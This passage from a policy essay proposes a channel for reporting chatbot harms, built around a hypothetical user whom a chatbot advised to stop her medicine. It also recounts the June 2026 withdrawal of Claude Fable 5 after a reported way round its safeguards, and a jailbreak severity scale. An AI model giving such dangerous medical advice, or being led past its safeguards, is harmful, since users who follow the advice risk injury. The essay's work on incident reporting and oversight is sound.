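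The channel would then order the provider to preserve the conversation, the exact model version, the instructions the provider added to Nora's words, and any filters in use. Investigators would need all of these to reproduce the answer. They would also need any information about her saved in the chatbot's memory, because without it they would be testing a different setup from the one she used.

This order conflicts with Nora's privacy, because the provider can't find her conversation without knowing which account to search. The channel could order the provider to preserve the model version immediately, which doesn't require a name, and identify her account only with her consent. Requiring providers to automatically seal the records of every account they ban, perhaps for six months, would protect her better, because it would preserve her conversation without anyone naming her. Users who wanted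 their data deleted would need a way to opt out.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is a good model for keeping a reporter's identity confidential. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a body other than the regulator. NASA can promise anonymity, and reporters get some protection from penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. A user who fears losing an account is in much the same position as a pilot who fears losing a certificate. But the FAA can protect pilots by choosing not to use its own powers, whereas a chatbot channel would need a law or an agreement to stop a private company from banning users who report.

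### Investigating and publishing it

Someone at the channel would next decide how urgent Nora's report was. Gailmard and colleagues note that the FDA considers how severe an event was, whether anyone had seen it before, and whether the product caused it. Nora's report would rate as severe because she was in hospital. The reviewer couldn't yet know whether the chatbot was the cause, but that shouldn't delay the investigation, because other people may be getting the same advice.

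Investigators could now put her question to the preserved model 200 times. If the advice to stop her medicine appeared in 12 runs, the failure rate would be about 6%, and the provider could hardly dismiss the original answer as a fluke. If the advice never appeared, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean up to 300 dangerous answers a month if 20,000 people a month asked similar questions. A clean test would therefore justify lowering the priority of her report, but not discarding it.

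The provider would have a fixed time, say 30 days, to reply to Nora. It should tell her whether it found the conversation, whether it could reproduce the answer, and what it changed. If it disagreed with the investigators, it should explain why.

Her report would also join a pool of similar ones, and the channel would have to look within subgroups. Suppose it has 10,000 reports about her chatbot, of which only 40, or 0.4%, concern advice to stop a medicine. If 200 of the 10,000 come from people who had mentioned bipolar disorder, and 20 of the 40 are among them, the share in that group is 10%, about 50 times the share among everyone else. Dai and colleagues describe a similar pattern with Covid vaccines. Doctors first discussed heart inflammation as a general side effect, and later analysis of the reports showed that the added risk was in younger men.

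FLARE-AI can't pool reports itself, because it doesn't store them centrally. That protects people's privacy, but it means the organisations receiving the reports have to find the patterns.

Finally, the channel would publish a short entry stating that an adult with a mood disorder went to hospital after a named chatbot advised stopping a prescribed medicine. The entry would give the model version, the test results and the provider's reply, but not Nora's age, her town or the transcript.

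| Part of the channel | Where something like it exists | What chatbot users still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Intake without an account | FLARE-AI, incident databases, drug and vehicle regulators | A recipient that must investigate |
| Confidential identity | NASA's aviation system | Protection that binds AI providers |
| Preserving logs and model version | NHTSA can demand carmakers' records, and EU users can ask companies to keep personal data | A fast order covering the whole system |
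| Severity sorting | Drug and vehicle regulators | An agreed scale for harm to users |
| Reply from the provider | US consumer finance | A deadline and required contents |
| Pooling similar cases | Vaccine safety monitoring | Shared categories and access to enough reports |
| Publication | Incident databases, and anonymised aviation reports | Test results alongside the allegation |

A small version of the pooling already exists for AI in medicine. Dai and colleagues cite a study of software that writes notes of doctors' appointments, in which a hospital system analysed feedback from its own clinicians and found types of error that could affect patients' safety. The hospital system could tell the clinicians and the software company its findings. Nora has no employer or hospital to act as an intermediary between her and her provider.

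### False reports and floods

A channel that anyone can use will attract false reports. A competitor might report harmful answers that the AI never gave, or an angry online group might file the same complaint thousands of times. Dai and colleagues compare this risk to "review bombing", in which crowds post hostile reviews of a product.

Investigators could check a sample of suspicious reports against the provider's logs. Suppose 500 people report on the same day that one chatbot gave them dangerous medical advice. The channel could ask the provider for the records behind 20 of those reports, chosen at random. If 18 of the conversations never took place, the channel could set the whole batch aside until each reporter supplied better evidence. The provider has an interest in denying that a conversation happened, so an inspector would sometimes need to search its records directly. Providers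 could also digitally sign exported conversations, which would let the channel verify the text without asking the provider.

Machine-written reports are a bigger practical worry, and software security already faces them. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for OpenAI and others, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026. Most were false alarms or low-quality AI-generated findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty programme in April because it received too many poor reports. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that Google had stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its bounty for open-source software.

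curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its paid bounty for security vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026 after months of junk reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a blog post by its creator, Daniel Stenberg, reports that junk stopped being a problem after curl returned to the HackerOne platform in March, but that the project was now struggling with too many good reports. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and almost all of them appeared to involve AI. Of these reports, 15% to 16% identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common.

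Ending the payments probably removed one reason to send junk, but AI tools also improved over the same period, so the change can't be attributed to money alone. A channel for people like Nora wouldn't pay them, which should discourage people from sending speculative reports in bulk. But even with better reports, curl's staff read six or seven for each vulnerability they confirm. Curl's developers can also test a claim on their own computers, while the channel's staff would often have to wait for a provider to check one.

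Banning AI-written reports would be a mistake, because someone who has just left hospital or is writing in a second language might well ask a chatbot to help describe what happened. It would make more sense to limit how many reports one person can file each day, group near-identical ones, and ask for a date and, if the person has one, a screenshot or conversation link.

### Private and dangerous details

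Nora's transcript may name her psychiatrist or describe her brother's health, and neither agreed to appear in a report. The form should ask her to remove such details before she sends the transcript, and staff should check again before passing anything on. They can't delete all personal information, because her diagnosis may explain the failure. The channel would need to keep the full transcript, tightly restrict access to it, and publish only the summary.

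Longpre, Zhu and colleagues note that possessing or submitting child sexual abuse material can be illegal even as evidence, and that few reporting systems give guidance about this. FLARE-AI therefore asks users at the start whether their report involves such material and, if it does, directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

Other reports could help an attacker, such as a description of how to get weapon instructions from a chatbot, and a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. The channel could store working attack methods in a separate, more secure system and delay publishing them until providers had fixed the problem. Nora's report doesn't need that delay. Knowing that a chatbot gives bad advice about her medicine wouldn't help anyone attack a patient, and publishing quickly might stop another patient from following the advice.

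### Lawsuits and cost

If everything providers tell investigators can be used in lawsuits against them, their lawyers will advise them to say very little. Gailmard and colleagues found that several American reporting systems include some protection from civil liability. A chatbot channel could similarly keep a provider's internal analysis out of court while leaving the conversation available to the user. If the protection also covered the conversation, Nora could lose her best evidence by reporting what happened.

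*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that secrecy can end up costing companies more than disclosure. Tobacco companies hid their own research on smoking, and their 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. AI companies may not be hiding anything comparable, so the example illustrates the risk of concealment but can't be used to estimate how much a reporting channel would save them.

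The channel also needs funding. If it received 100,000 reports a year, spent 20 minutes reading each one, and investigated 2% of them for 40 hours each, it would need about 63 full-time staff. At $200,000 each per year, they would cost nearly $13 million, before computing and security. That is more than the US AI Safety Institute's entire 2024 budget, which Gailmard and colleagues give as $10 million, but it would be a small expense for the largest AI companies. They could pay through a compulsory levy based on their number of users, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its contribution after a critical finding.

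A broader system could cost far more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that running the federal government's mandatory reporting system for cyberattacks would cost billions of dollars over ten years. A channel for reporting chatbot failures should probably start with those that led to medical treatment, serious financial loss or a threat to someone's safety, and add other categories once its staff can answer the reports they already have.

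### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a weakness in Claude Fable 5. The report led to all the model's users losing access.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The model had strong safeguards for general use. A few trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials on Thursday evening to share its researchers' report of a way to bypass the safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

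On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said the government gave it 90 minutes to do so and had not previously told it of a national security threat. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

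Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government later let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about two and a half weeks after it disappeared. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

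The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic called it narrow and found that weaker models, including competitors' models, could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. Outsiders can't fully judge the decision without the government's reasons, and Anthropic complained that the order didn't give specific ones.

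This emergency order under export law shows what can happen when the recipient of a report has the power to withdraw a product and uses that power before everyone has examined the evidence, but it doesn't show how a reporting channel for users would work. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had presumably done nothing wrong. If users thought that reporting one bad answer could get a chatbot withdrawn for everyone, some who relied on it would not report problems.

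A channel should therefore match the remedy to the danger. In Nora's case, the provider might first add a warning to answers about stopping medicines, or send those questions to a more cautious model. A complete withdrawal would make sense if the failure were widespread, severe and impossible to contain otherwise. The decision should come with published reasons and a review date.

Users kept access to Anthropic's other models during the withdrawal of Fable 5, so it was not an account ban. But anyone investigating a bad answer from Fable 5 couldn't repeat the prompt for two and a half weeks, and when the model came back, its filters had changed. A preservation order therefore needs to cover withdrawn models and old filters.

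After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Both are sensible for security, but Nora's report would score close to zero on every measure because there was no attacker, so a company could follow the scale and still leave her report unread.

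### Who should run the channel

Voluntary databases, industry bodies and regulators would each be good at different parts of this work.

| | Voluntary database | Industry body | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from providers | High if its funding is independent | Low | Usually high, but open to political pressure |
| Power to obtain logs | None | Whatever members agree to share | Can order disclosure if the law allows |
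| Speed | Can publish quickly but may never confirm a case | Fast when members want to cooperate | Varies from one day to many years |

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two voluntary databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which held 657 and 905 entries in May 2024. The two record different information, so their data is hard to combine. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident and haven't won enough support from industry and government. They can also run out of money. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension that checked drivers' pay and no longer exists.

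An industry body could get technical details to the right engineers within hours, and its members could warn each other about a shared flaw. But it would be a poor judge of complaints against its own members, and a company could refuse to hand over embarrassing logs.

A regulator could demand the logs, but it might not use its powers well. NHTSA had evidence of the General Motors ignition defect for more than ten years before the recall, while the Commerce Department acted on Fable 5 within a day. Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. They found that few systems succeed at both learning from incidents and holding companies responsible, because people speak less freely to someone who can punish them.

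As in aviation, an independent public body and a regulator could divide the work. The public body could receive Nora's report, protect her identity, order the provider to preserve the evidence, and publish its own findings. It would refer serious or repeated failures to the regulator, which alone could fine the provider or withdraw its model. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents without regulating the companies involved, shows that such a body can work with industry and still be independent of it.

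This arrangement needs legislation, since no provider has to obey an order to preserve conversations from a body with no legal powers. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only China, the EU, California and South Korea as having mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China also requires providers to offer channels through which users can report problems, but those reports go to the provider. Until a legislature acts, a voluntary body could start by collecting, pooling and publishing reports, and by recording publicly each time a provider refused to preserve a conversation.
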